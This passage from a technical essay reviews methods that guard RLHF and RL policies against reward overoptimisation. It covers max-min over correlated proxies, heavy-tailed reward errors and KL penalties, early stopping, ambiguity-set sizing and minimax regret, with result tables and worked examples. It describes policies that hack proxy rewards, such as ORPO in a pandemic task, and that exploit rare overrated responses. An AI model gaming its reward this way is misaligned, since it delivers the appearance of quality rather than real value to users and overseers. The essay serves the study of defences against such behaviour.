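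In the three-response example from the first section, the correlation is 0.82. By the formula, the policy trained with $\tau=0.1$ improves by at least 0.48 standard deviations, and the one trained with $\tau=0.02$ loses at most 1.74. Both bounds equal the actual change in quality, because with three responses the set contains only two rewards, and the true one is the worse of the two for both policies. With more responses, a policy will usually do better under the true reward than under the worst reward in the set.

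### Rewards made of known features

A set this large contains many implausible rewards. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a second version, linear max-min, which only considers rewards of the form $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists known features and the weights $\theta$ are unknown but nonnegative. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The conditions on mean, variance and correlation still apply, and with three features they leave at most a curve of possible weights, so this set is much smaller than the general one.

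To find the worst weights, the method first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal size under the reference policy. For given multipliers, a simple formula then gives the worst weights, with negative values replaced by zero. Training alternates between finding these weights and improving the policy. The requirement that the weights on the transformed features be non-negative is questionable, because it is not equivalent to requiring non-negative weights on the original features.

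The worst-case weights also show a designer which features a policy is vulnerable to. In the pandemic task, the largest weight for most policies was on the feature that rewards less strict lockdown stages.

### What the tests of the max-min method found

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments, again with five seeds. Their baselines were ORPO, a version called ORPO* that updates the discriminator many more times, and, for the language model, a reward ensemble. They added ORPO* because they found that the original discriminator was undertrained and let the policy behave in ways the reference policy never did. In their analysis, the error of the density ratio falls with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

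The true rewards, in original units, were:

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

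Max-min beat the reference policy in every task, while ORPO hacked the reward in the pandemic task. But ORPO earned more true reward than max-min in traffic, the tomato task and the language model task. In the two tasks where max-min did better than ORPO, ORPO* did about as well as max-min, so the better discriminator could explain the gain. The ensemble reached 16.12 with the language model, a smaller improvement than ORPO's or max-min's. The linear version did best in the pandemic task and almost matched ORPO in traffic.

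The case for max-min rests on the worst-case scores, in standard deviations of reward:

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

The ensemble scored −1.70. Max-min has the best score in every task except the tomato one, often by a very large margin. However, these scores are values of the formula that max-min maximises, at a correlation chosen to give max-min its best score. ORPO maximises something else, so it should be expected to score lower.

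The scores also show that training fell well short of the optimum. As before, the reference policy has a worst-case value of zero, so an exact solution could never score below zero, but every max-min score in the table is negative. By the method's own criterion, the reference policy is better than all of these trained policies, and none of them is guaranteed to improve on it.

The figures for the language model also don't fit on a single scale. With $r=0.4$, max-min's proxy gain of 0.84 and worst-case score of −0.10 imply $\chi^2\approx0.93$. No standardised reward can then rise by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}\approx0.97$ standard deviations, but the reported rise in gold reward is 5.38. Either the estimated density ratio was too small or the gold reward was on a different scale. The glucose figures have the same problem.

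The largest losses are a poor guide to what is likely to happen. In the pandemic task, ORPO scored −5.3 million, although its true reward fell by only one standard deviation. That score implies a $\chi^2$ of about $5\times10^{13}$, which a few extremely rare states could produce.

Restricting the worst case to linear rewards makes the scores less extreme. If the designer knows the right features, linear max-min has worst-case scores of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, compared with −0.06 and −1.11 for max-min. When Liu and colleagues scored the policies with the features of the true reward, some of which were missing in training, linear max-min fell to −0.12 and −0.17, while max-min stayed the same. They also drew 1,000 linear rewards at each of several correlations with the proxy and averaged each policy's results. Over a wide range of correlations, max-min had the highest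 average and the lowest variance in both tasks. These results are better evidence of robustness than the worst-case scores because they don't depend on a single extreme reward, although the rewards still come from a set defined by the same assumption.

### Angles and early stopping

A correlation is the cosine of an angle. If we treat rewards as vectors and weight each state-action pair by how often the reference policy visits it, a correlation of 0.4 means an angle of 66° between the proxy and the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) had already studied a set defined by an angle without those weights. It contains all rewards of a given size within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, after removing the parts of each reward that no policy can affect. Two rewards at an angle of zero rank all policies alike. Because rarely visited state-action pairs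 count as much as common ones, the set limits errors even for pairs the reference policy never visits, but a designer has to know something about the true reward there.

Their remedy is to stop training early. With each step, the policy's occupancy measure moves some distance in some direction. If that direction makes an angle $\alpha$ with the proxy, the proxy reward rises by $\cos\alpha$ times its largest possible rate. A true reward up to $\theta$ away from the proxy may make an angle of $\alpha+\theta$ with the step, and it falls if this exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop when

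$$\frac{\text{rise in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\times\text{largest possible rate}.$$

For $\theta=30°$, this means stopping once the proxy reward rises at less than half its largest rate, and for $\theta=66°$, at less than about 92% of it. If the rate of improvement only falls during training, as it does under steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy with the best worst case among those training passes through.

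Karwowski and colleagues also derive the best policy overall, which maximises the component of its occupancy measure along the proxy minus $\tan\theta$ times the component perpendicular to the proxy. The max-min objective has the same form, since dividing it by $r$ gives $g-\tan\theta\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$, where $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is $r$ and so $\tan\theta=\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$. The later method adds weighting by the reference policy's behaviour and a way to estimate the terms in large environments.

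The experiments covered gridworlds, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states, using randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping, given the correct angle, prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule stops training as soon as any reward in the set would start to fall, even though most others would still be rising.

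## Ambiguity sets that are too small or too large

Karwowski and colleagues could give their stopping rule the correct angle, but a developer has to guess it, or any other number that determines the size of the ambiguity set. If the set is too small, the true reward may lie outside it, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. If the set is too large, the policy learns little or nothing from the preference data.

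### What a set that misses the true reward costs

The proof of the guarantee splits the loss into three brackets and needs containment only for the last one, $\underline R(\pi_w)-R(\pi_w,r^*)$. That bracket is positive exactly when every reward in the set overrates the chosen policy. Its size is easy to bound for the set of all rewards within root-mean-square distance $\varepsilon$ of the proxy. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the proxy's actual root-mean-square error on the data. The worst-case value of a policy is its proxy value minus $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient, and its true value is within $\varepsilon^*\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ of the proxy value. Therefore

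$$R(\pi_c,r^*)-R(\pi_w,r^*)\ \le\ (\varepsilon^*+\varepsilon)\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}+(\varepsilon^*-\varepsilon)\sqrt{C(\pi_w)}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the earlier bound for an ordinary policy, and at $\varepsilon=\varepsilon^*$ it is the bound for a worst-case policy. Between these radii, the leftover error $\varepsilon^*-\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{C(\pi_w)}$, which depends on how far the optimised policy has moved from the data. The original problem then returns, because training selects that policy for scoring well on an objective that still overrates some responses.

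An ambiguity set that is slightly too small can give no protection. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good except one, which is worth 1 less and has a reference probability of 0.0001. The proxy scores this response 9 higher than the others, an overestimate of 10, so the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.1. If value is measured relative to the reference policy, raising the response's probability to $q$ changes the worst-case value by about $(9-100\varepsilon)(q-0.0001)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the set's radius. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0.09, the policy does not move from the reference. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.08, only a fifth below the actual error, the policy always gives the bad response, as it would without the guard.

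### Rare large errors and the KL penalty

A developer who measures a reward model's error on held-out data gets an average, which rare responses hardly affect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when those rare responses have very large errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

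$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0.$$

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, they prove, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The construction picks a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, without changing the proportions within the groups above and below it. The mean proxy reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about

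$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)},$$

where $X$ is now the proxy reward. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls to zero as $t$ increases. Here are the divergences for $c=10$ and two example tails:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL, heavy tail $\Pr(X>t)=t^{-3}$ | KL, light tail $\Pr(X>t)=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
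| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The mean proxy reward rises by about 15 in each heavy-tailed case and by about 10 in each light-tailed one. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the true reward is light-tailed, its mean cannot move far when the KL divergence is small. As the divergence goes to zero, the proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while the true reward ends no higher than it was under the reference policy. The result applies to language models because a response's reward depends only on the finished text, and adjusting token probabilities can produce any reweighting of whole responses.

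The ambiguity set behind a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ contains only rewards for which the average of $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ is at most 1, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the proxy overrates a response. If $\Delta$ is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every $\tau$. The true reward then lies outside the set however strong the penalty is, and adjusting reward levels cannot bring it in.

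The average error does not reveal the problem. The heavy-tailed distribution in the table has a standard deviation of only 0.87, and values above 1,000 contribute just 0.1% of its mean square. A chi-squared penalty with this standard deviation as its radius does much better. It subtracts about 274 from the value of the policy in the second row, far more than the gain of 15. But if the tail falls only as $1/t^2$, the variance is infinite and no radius is large enough for a chi-squared penalty either.

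Optimising the proxy works better when the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\text{proxy}/\tau}$, which is the product of one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Because the two are independent, weakening the penalty favours responses with higher true reward, whatever the errors are. Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean true reward then grows without limit if the true reward has no upper bound.

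Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it don't suffice. In one counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The proxy is thus right on average at every quality level, and its tails are light. But nearly all the responses with very high proxy rewards are mediocre ones with large errors. Selecting responses above an ever higher proxy threshold brings the mean true reward to 1 and no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the mediocre range the better responses pass a high threshold more often.)

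Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random token sequences looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found little to exploit. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean proxy reward by only about 0.02. These results describe the models' scores, not their errors, and 16,000 samples are too few to show what happens once in a billion responses. If the errors are light-tailed, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured more likely came from dependence between error and quality, as Kwa and colleagues suggest.

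### How the policy falls back as the set grows

Enlarging the set enough makes it contain the true reward, but a set that is too large stops the policy from improving. With one prompt, and the reference policy as both the baseline and the source of the data, a policy's worst-case improvement is its proxy gain minus $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. If $\varepsilon\ge\sigma$, no policy has a positive worst-case improvement and the reference policy is optimal, because the set then contains a reward that rates all responses equally, and no policy can improve on the reference under that reward.

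The radius also has a lower limit, which is smaller than the proxy's error. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies beat the reference policy, so the set need only contain a rescaled copy of the true reward to guarantee that the policy does no worse than the reference. The nearest copy lies at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\text{corr}^2}$ from the proxy, where corr is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. This is the penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues derived for ORPO. A radius between this distance and $\sigma$ gives a valid guarantee and still allows the policy to improve.

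In the three-response example from the first section, where the proxy overrates the rare third response, $\sigma$ is 0.093 and the lower limit is 0.053. The best policy at each radius is as follows:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | First response | Second response | Third response | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0.82 |
| 0.053 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 0.86 |
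| 0.09 | 94% | 0% | 6% | 0.87 |
| above 0.093 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |

Quality is best at a radius just below the one that freezes the policy, so a developer who makes the radius slightly larger for safety could lose the whole improvement. The set would need a radius of 0.096 to contain the true reward on its original scale, which is already too large. The range of useful radii is wide here because the correlation is 0.82. At a correlation of 0.4, the range runs only from $0.92\sigma$ to $\sigma$.

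Without a baseline, and with an unweighted budget for the errors, the policy falls back to something much worse than the reference policy. In the coupled sets of Gadot and colleagues, a large enough radius makes the proxy reward irrelevant, and the best policy then spreads its time as evenly as it can over all states and actions. A similar thing happens if the absolute errors on each prompt's responses may add up to at most $\delta$. For this case, Wang and colleagues, whose Wasserstein paper compares worst-case value with worst-case regret, show that the worst-case policy maximises

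$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\hat r(y)-\delta\max_y\pi(y).$$

The solution gives equal probability to the $k$ responses with the highest proxy rewards, and $k$ grows with the budget $\delta$. If the proxy rewards fall from 1.0 in steps of 0.1, a budget of 0.5 makes the policy choose equally among the top three responses. With a very large budget, all strings of tokens, including gibberish, become equally likely.

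In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the worst-case-value method raised the gold reward by at most 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. The paper attributes the difference to excessive pessimism. However, the worst-case-value method received the same budget information as the regret method, and the paper describes a search over settings only for the regret method, so a smaller budget might have improved the worst-case-value method's results.

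The max-min method for correlated proxies shows what can happen in practice at both extremes. Liu and colleagues trained it with assumed correlations from 0.1, which gives the largest set, to 0.9, which gives the smallest. The resulting true rewards were:

| Environment | Reference policy | Correlation 0.1 | Best correlation tried | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −1,428 | −733 (at 0.4) | −1,337 |
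| Pandemic | −12.01 | −18.48 | −11.01 (at 0.7) | −11.05 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −169.3 | −33.3 (at 0.8) | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.13 | 8.24 (at 0.4) | 0.37 |

In theory, too large a set can only prevent improvement over the reference policy, since that policy is always available. In these runs, however, the largest set produced a policy that performed well below the reference policy in all four environments, so a developer can't assume that enlarging the set is harmless. One plausible reason is that at a correlation of 0.1 the objective consists almost entirely of the penalty, which depends on an estimated density ratio, so errors in that estimate would strongly affect training.

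### Responses that the reference policy never gives

If an ambiguity set limits only average errors under the reference policy, any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives has a worst-case value of minus infinity. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, which would rule this out, but developers often sample with a cutoff that discards the least likely tokens, so responses containing those tokens never occur in the data. Even without a cutoff, a response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ is effectively absent from the data.

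The remedy is to assume a lowest possible reward. The worst-case value of a policy then falls by the share of time it spends outside the reference policy's behaviour, multiplied by the size of that lowest reward. In the tomato task, Liu and colleagues found that the policy trained at a correlation of 0.7 spent about 1% of its time on state-action pairs that the reference policy had not visited in 1,000 sampled trajectories, compared with 0.001% for the policy trained at 0.4. With a lowest reward of −100, the corrections are about −1 and −0.001. Their main worst-case scores omit this correction, so they do not account for the behaviour on which the proxy is least tested. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no unvisited pairs for any policy, which Liu and colleagues think may reflect the discriminator's limitations rather than the policies' good behaviour.

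### Confidence levels and percentiles

The standard way to choose a radius is to fix a confidence level and make the set large enough to contain the true reward with that probability. Zhu and colleagues size their ellipsoid this way. Such sets are often much larger than they need to be for a guarantee about one policy.

In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), Delage and Mannor state the goal in terms of the policy's return instead. Given a probability distribution over possible rewards, one looks for the policy with the highest value $y$ that it reaches with probability at least $1-\delta$:

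$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(R(\pi,r)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Suppose the reward is linear in $d$ features and, given the data, its weights are normally distributed with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $S$. The return of a policy with average features $m_\pi$ is then normal as well, and for $\delta=5\%$ the solution to the inner problem is

$$y=m_\pi^\top\hat\theta-1.645\sqrt{m_\pi^\top S\,m_\pi}.$$

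The lower bound $y$ is the policy's worst-case value over an ellipsoid with a radius of 1.645 standard deviations. An ellipsoid that contains all the weights with 95% probability has to be larger, because an error in any direction could put the weights outside it. Its radius is 4.3 standard deviations for 10 features and 65 for 4,096. With 10 features, the smaller ellipsoid contains the true weights only about 1.2% of the time, yet $y$ is a valid lower bound on the policy's value with 95% probability. The bound holds whenever at least one reward in the set gives the chosen policy a value no higher than the true reward does.

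Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that using confidence regions as ambiguity sets for uncertain transitions leads to overly conservative policies. They instead use Bayesian inference to optimise the size and position of sets that give the same guarantee without being confidence regions. An earlier version, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), reports that such sets can give much tighter estimates of a safe return.

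The set can be smaller because the setting is Bayesian. Once the data are fixed, so is the policy that training selects, and only the reward remains uncertain. The 95% therefore applies to the selected policy. Without a prior distribution, a guarantee must account for training's tendency to favour policies whose values the data happen to overestimate, so it needs a larger set. The Bayesian approach requires the prior and the shape of the uncertainty to be about right. A normal distribution gives almost no probability to the rare large errors that Kwa and colleagues worry about. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues suggest using the low quantiles of the reward distribution, because estimates of their entropic formula become unstable.

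### How recent methods set the radius

In most of the experiments on language models, researchers chose the radius by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tuned AdvPO over four values. Such trials are hard to judge because the true reward is unavailable.

To choose the correlation for max-min, Liu and colleagues trained a policy at each correlation, calculated its worst-case return at that same correlation, and set out to keep the one with the highest return. This avoids using the true reward, but the returns are not comparable, because assuming a higher correlation raises the worst-case return of any policy with a positive proxy gain. In the tomato task, the policy trained at 0.4 has a worst-case return of −1.66 if the assumed correlation is 0.1, −1.37 at 0.4 and −0.05 at 0.9. The rule therefore favours optimistic assumptions. It picked 0.9 for the glucose task, where 0.8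 gave a higher true reward.

Liu and colleagues departed from the rule in the tomato task. They used 0.4, which gave the policy with the highest true reward, even though the policy trained at 0.2 had a better worst-case return (−0.72 versus −1.37). The 0.4 policy also spent far less time on unvisited state-action pairs, which may be why they chose it.

Scoring all the policies at one correlation would make the scores comparable, but the policy with the highest score wouldn't necessarily be good. In the tomato task, at an assumed correlation of 0.4, the policy trained at 0.1 scores −1.12, which is higher than the score of the policy trained at 0.4. Yet its true reward is 0.13, compared with 8.24 for the policy trained at 0.4.

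Liu and colleagues say there is no principled method yet for choosing the correlation, and suggest estimating it from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour for which the true reward is known. If 100 rated responses show a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious developer would use the lower end. With 1,000 ratings, the interval narrows to 0.56 to 0.64. The developer must be willing to treat these numerical ratings as the true reward, but collecting a hundred of them costs little compared with collecting the data needed to train a reward model.

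Wang and colleagues score a small pilot sample of responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and use the average difference, a direct measure of the proxy's error, as the initial budget. They tune the remaining settings on validation prompts, again with the gold model. A practitioner has no gold model, and anyone who had one could train on it directly. Wang and colleagues also use the same gold model to compute their reported results, so the tuning may have inflated them.

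Their budget also grows during training in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The justification is an inequality closely related to the one behind the KL set. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[|\hat r-r^*|\big]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda|\hat r-r^*|}\big]\Big).$$

Wang and colleagues treat the last term as an unknown constant, since it doesn't depend on the current policy. It seems right for the budget to grow as the policy moves away from familiar responses, and a growing budget did better than a fixed one in their tests. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, the constant is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound. The rule also gives the same budget to any two policies at the same KL divergence, even though a reward error could do much more damage under one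 than the other, as the earlier comparison with best-of-135 sampling showed.

### Shrinking the set with new comparisons

Instead of choosing a better radius for the old data, a developer can collect comparisons on responses from the current policy. If a share $f$ of the data comes from policy $\pi$, no response is more than $1/f$ times as likely under $\pi$ as in the data, so

$$C(\pi)\le\frac1f.$$

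If a tenth of the data comes from the current policy, $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ is at most 3.2. It was about 50 in the earlier example of a policy that gave a very rare response half the time. New data from the current policy also expose the errors it has learned to exploit. In the heavy-tailed example, responses with proxy rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion samples from the reference policy. The exploiting policy gives them 1% of the time, so 1,000 of its responses would include about ten.

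For linear rewards, we can calculate how fast the penalty shrinks. Suppose it is $b\sqrt s$, as in AdvPO, with $s=g^\top M^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the difference in average features between the policy and the baseline. Adding $n$ comparisons whose feature difference is $g$, each of which adds $gg^\top$ to $M$, reduces the penalty to

$$b\sqrt{\frac{s}{1+ns}}.$$

If $s=1$, a hundred such comparisons cut the penalty by a factor of ten, but a hundred comparisons between typical reference responses might hardly change it.

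One round of new comparisons isn't enough, because training on the improved reward model produces another policy, which the data may again cover poorly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), studies repeated rounds in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated preferences. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains in performance also diminished. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Later comparisons therefore don't fully replace caution in the first round, when the reward model has been trained only on the reference policy's responses.

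## Minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case value

Some of a worst-case policy's caution is wasted. The reward that determines its worst-case value may be one under which no policy earns much, so preparing for it gains little. Minimax regret, a criterion that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in the 1950s, compares the policy under each possible reward with the best policy for that same reward:

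$$\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Big[\max_{\beta}R(\beta,r)-R(\pi,r)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the regret of $\pi$ under $r$. If the true reward function lies in the ambiguity set, the policy's true regret cannot exceed its worst-case regret. A constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels, as it does with a baseline. The two criteria lead to the same choice when the best achievable reward is the same under every reward function in the set, but they can differ otherwise.

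In the earlier example, response A's reward is between 0.65 and 0.75, and B's is between 0.40 and 1.20. Compared with giving the better response, always giving A can lose up to 0.55, and always giving B can lose up to 0.35. The minimax-regret policy balances these two losses by giving A 39% of the time and B 61%, so it loses at most 0.21 whichever response is better.

### Deciding what to ask

Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to MDPs with uncertain rewards in 2009, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They wanted to spare people from specifying a reward function in full. Their method is to ask a user about the reward, shrink the ambiguity set to fit the answer, and compute a new policy.

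Worst-case regret suits this purpose because it is an upper bound on how much further information could improve the policy. Suppose the developer in the example asks whether B's reward is at least 0.70. Either answer reduces the smallest achievable worst-case regret from 0.21 to less than 0.05. The highest achievable worst-case value stays at 0.65 after a "no" and rises only to 0.70 after a "yes", so it barely reflects how useful the question was.

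Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, use the current minimax-regret solution to help choose questions of this kind, and stop asking once the worst-case regret falls below a tolerance. They report that choosing questions based on regret works much better than choosing them based on worst-case value. RLHF usually doesn't use the policy in this way to choose comparisons, and its annotators judge which response is better, not whether a reward exceeds some number.

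### Why the general problem is hard

Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. Maximising worst-case value over the same kind of uncertainty set requires only linear programming.

The difference arises because regret includes an extra maximum, the value of the best policy. A fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, but the best policy's value is the maximum of many linear functions, so regret is convex in the reward. Finding the worst-case reward means maximising this convex function, which may have many separate peaks at the corners of the ambiguity set. With 40 state-action pairs, each with its own range of rewards, the set has about a trillion corners.

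The difficulty remains when regret is computed recursively. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that a policy's regret in a known MDP is the sum of the losses from its individual actions. But the loss from one action depends on what the best policy could earn afterwards, and therefore on the rewards at later states. An adversary who chooses rewards state by state would have to account for this dependence.

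One way to reduce the work is to consider only nondominated policies, those that are best under at least one reward in the set. The chosen policy's regret is always largest relative to one of these. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, list these policies and solve a small linear program for each to find the reward that gives it the largest advantage over the chosen policy. The length of the list depends mainly on the number of unknowns in the reward. In random MDPs with 64 states, two unknowns gave an average of two nondominated policies, found in about a second, while eight gave about 6,100, found in 22 hours.

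A partial list of policies can be good enough. If the best policy on the list is always within $\epsilon$ of the best policy overall, the resulting policy's worst-case regret is within $2\epsilon$ of the minimum. In tests with small MDPs, a list of 500 policies reduced $\epsilon$ to less than 1% of its initial value. But a reward model with thousands of weights in its last layer has far more unknowns than a problem with eight.

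Treating a whole response as one action avoids the combinatorial problem. For a single prompt, at least one of the best policies always gives the same response, so there is only one comparison policy per possible response. The number of possible responses is still huge, but the mathematics becomes simple enough to do by hand.

### Larger sets can make the policy bolder

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, illustrate the case for regret with a newspaper seller who buys copies at 0.1 and sells them at 2. An unsold copy costs 0.1, while a missed sale forgoes 1.9. Estimated demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The best order for this estimate is about 117 copies. Maximising worst-case value over a set of similar demand distributions lowers the order to about 112 because the worst case is low demand, even though ordering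 less saves very little in that case. For most of the normal distributions in the set, ordering 117 earns more than ordering 112, and the gain is much bigger than the loss under the others.

Minimising worst-case regret doesn't always change the decision. For strictly convex quadratic losses, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the ordinary solution already minimises worst-case regret at every radius of the ambiguity set, if the set is defined by a Wasserstein distance of order two or higher. To the criticism that regret-based policies may become more optimistic as the ambiguity set grows, they answer that a policy should become bolder if the possible gains outweigh the possible losses.

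That makes sense for newspapers but is less reassuring for a language model. Suppose we know that response A is worth 0.7, while the proxy gives an untested response B a reward of 0.5 with a margin of error $w$. Maximising worst-case value means always giving A. For $w>0.2$, minimising worst-case regret means giving B with probability $0.5-0.1/w$, which is 40% at $w=1$ and almost 50% at $w=10$. The less we know about B, the more often this second policy gives it, even though the proxy rates it below A. This happens because a wider margin increases both the possible regret from missing an excellent response and the possible regret from giving a terrible one.

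### From a Wasserstein set to a budget for each prompt

Wang and colleagues applied minimax regret to RLHF in May 2026. Users value the same response differently, so Wang and colleagues treat the unknown as a distribution of rewards across users. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the one that puts all its probability on the proxy reward. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another.

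This set reduces to something much simpler. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward across users. If users' rewards are on average at most $\delta$ away from the proxy, so is their mean. Conversely, any mean within $\delta$ is possible, since all users could share it. With absolute differences as the measure of distance, the set becomes

$$\sum_y|r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

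It is therefore an s-rectangular set with one error budget per prompt, and nothing about the spread of opinion among users remains.

Now fix a prompt, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$ and $\hat r_i$ its proxy reward. The regret against always giving response $i$ is $r_i-\sum_j\pi_jr_j$. Raising the reward of response $i$ by $\delta$ increases this difference by $\delta(1-\pi_i)$. Lowering some other response $j$ by $\delta$ increases it by only $\delta\pi_j$, which is never more. The adversary can therefore do the most damage by spending the whole budget on one response, and the worst-case regret is

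$$\delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

The response that the adversary raises is one with a high proxy reward and a low probability.

The policy that minimises this quantity follows a water-filling rule. Number the responses from the highest proxy reward to the lowest. Then, for some level $t$,

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t,\,0)}{\delta}\quad\text{for }i\ge2,$$

and the top response gets the remaining probability. The level is the lowest one that satisfies two conditions. The amounts by which rewards exceed $t$ must add up to at most $\delta$, and so must the amounts by which the responses above $t$ fall short of the top reward. As the radius grows, the level drops and more responses receive some probability. With a very large radius, all responses become equally likely, as they do when maximising worst-case value over this set.

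### Three responses scored 3, 2 and 0

As noted earlier, maximising worst-case value over this kind of set spreads probability equally over the top few responses. With proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and a radius of 2, using the top one, two or three responses gives worst-case values of 1, 1.5 and 1, so the policy gives the top two 50% each. For worst-case regret, the level is $t=1.5$, because the top two rewards exceed it by 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the radius. Dividing these excesses by the radius gives the first response a probability of 75% and the second 25%.

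| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | True reward if the proxy is right | True reward if the top response is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 |

The policy that maximises worst-case value has a larger worst-case regret than the ordinary policy. Its regret would be 1.5 if the first response were really worth 5, because it gives that response only half the time.

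Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as that of the worst-case-value policy whenever the true reward ranks all responses as the proxy does. In the table, the two rewards are 2.75 and 2.50. But when the proxy's ranking is right, the ordinary policy is the best of all and overoptimisation cannot occur, so the theorem covers only cases where no guard is needed.

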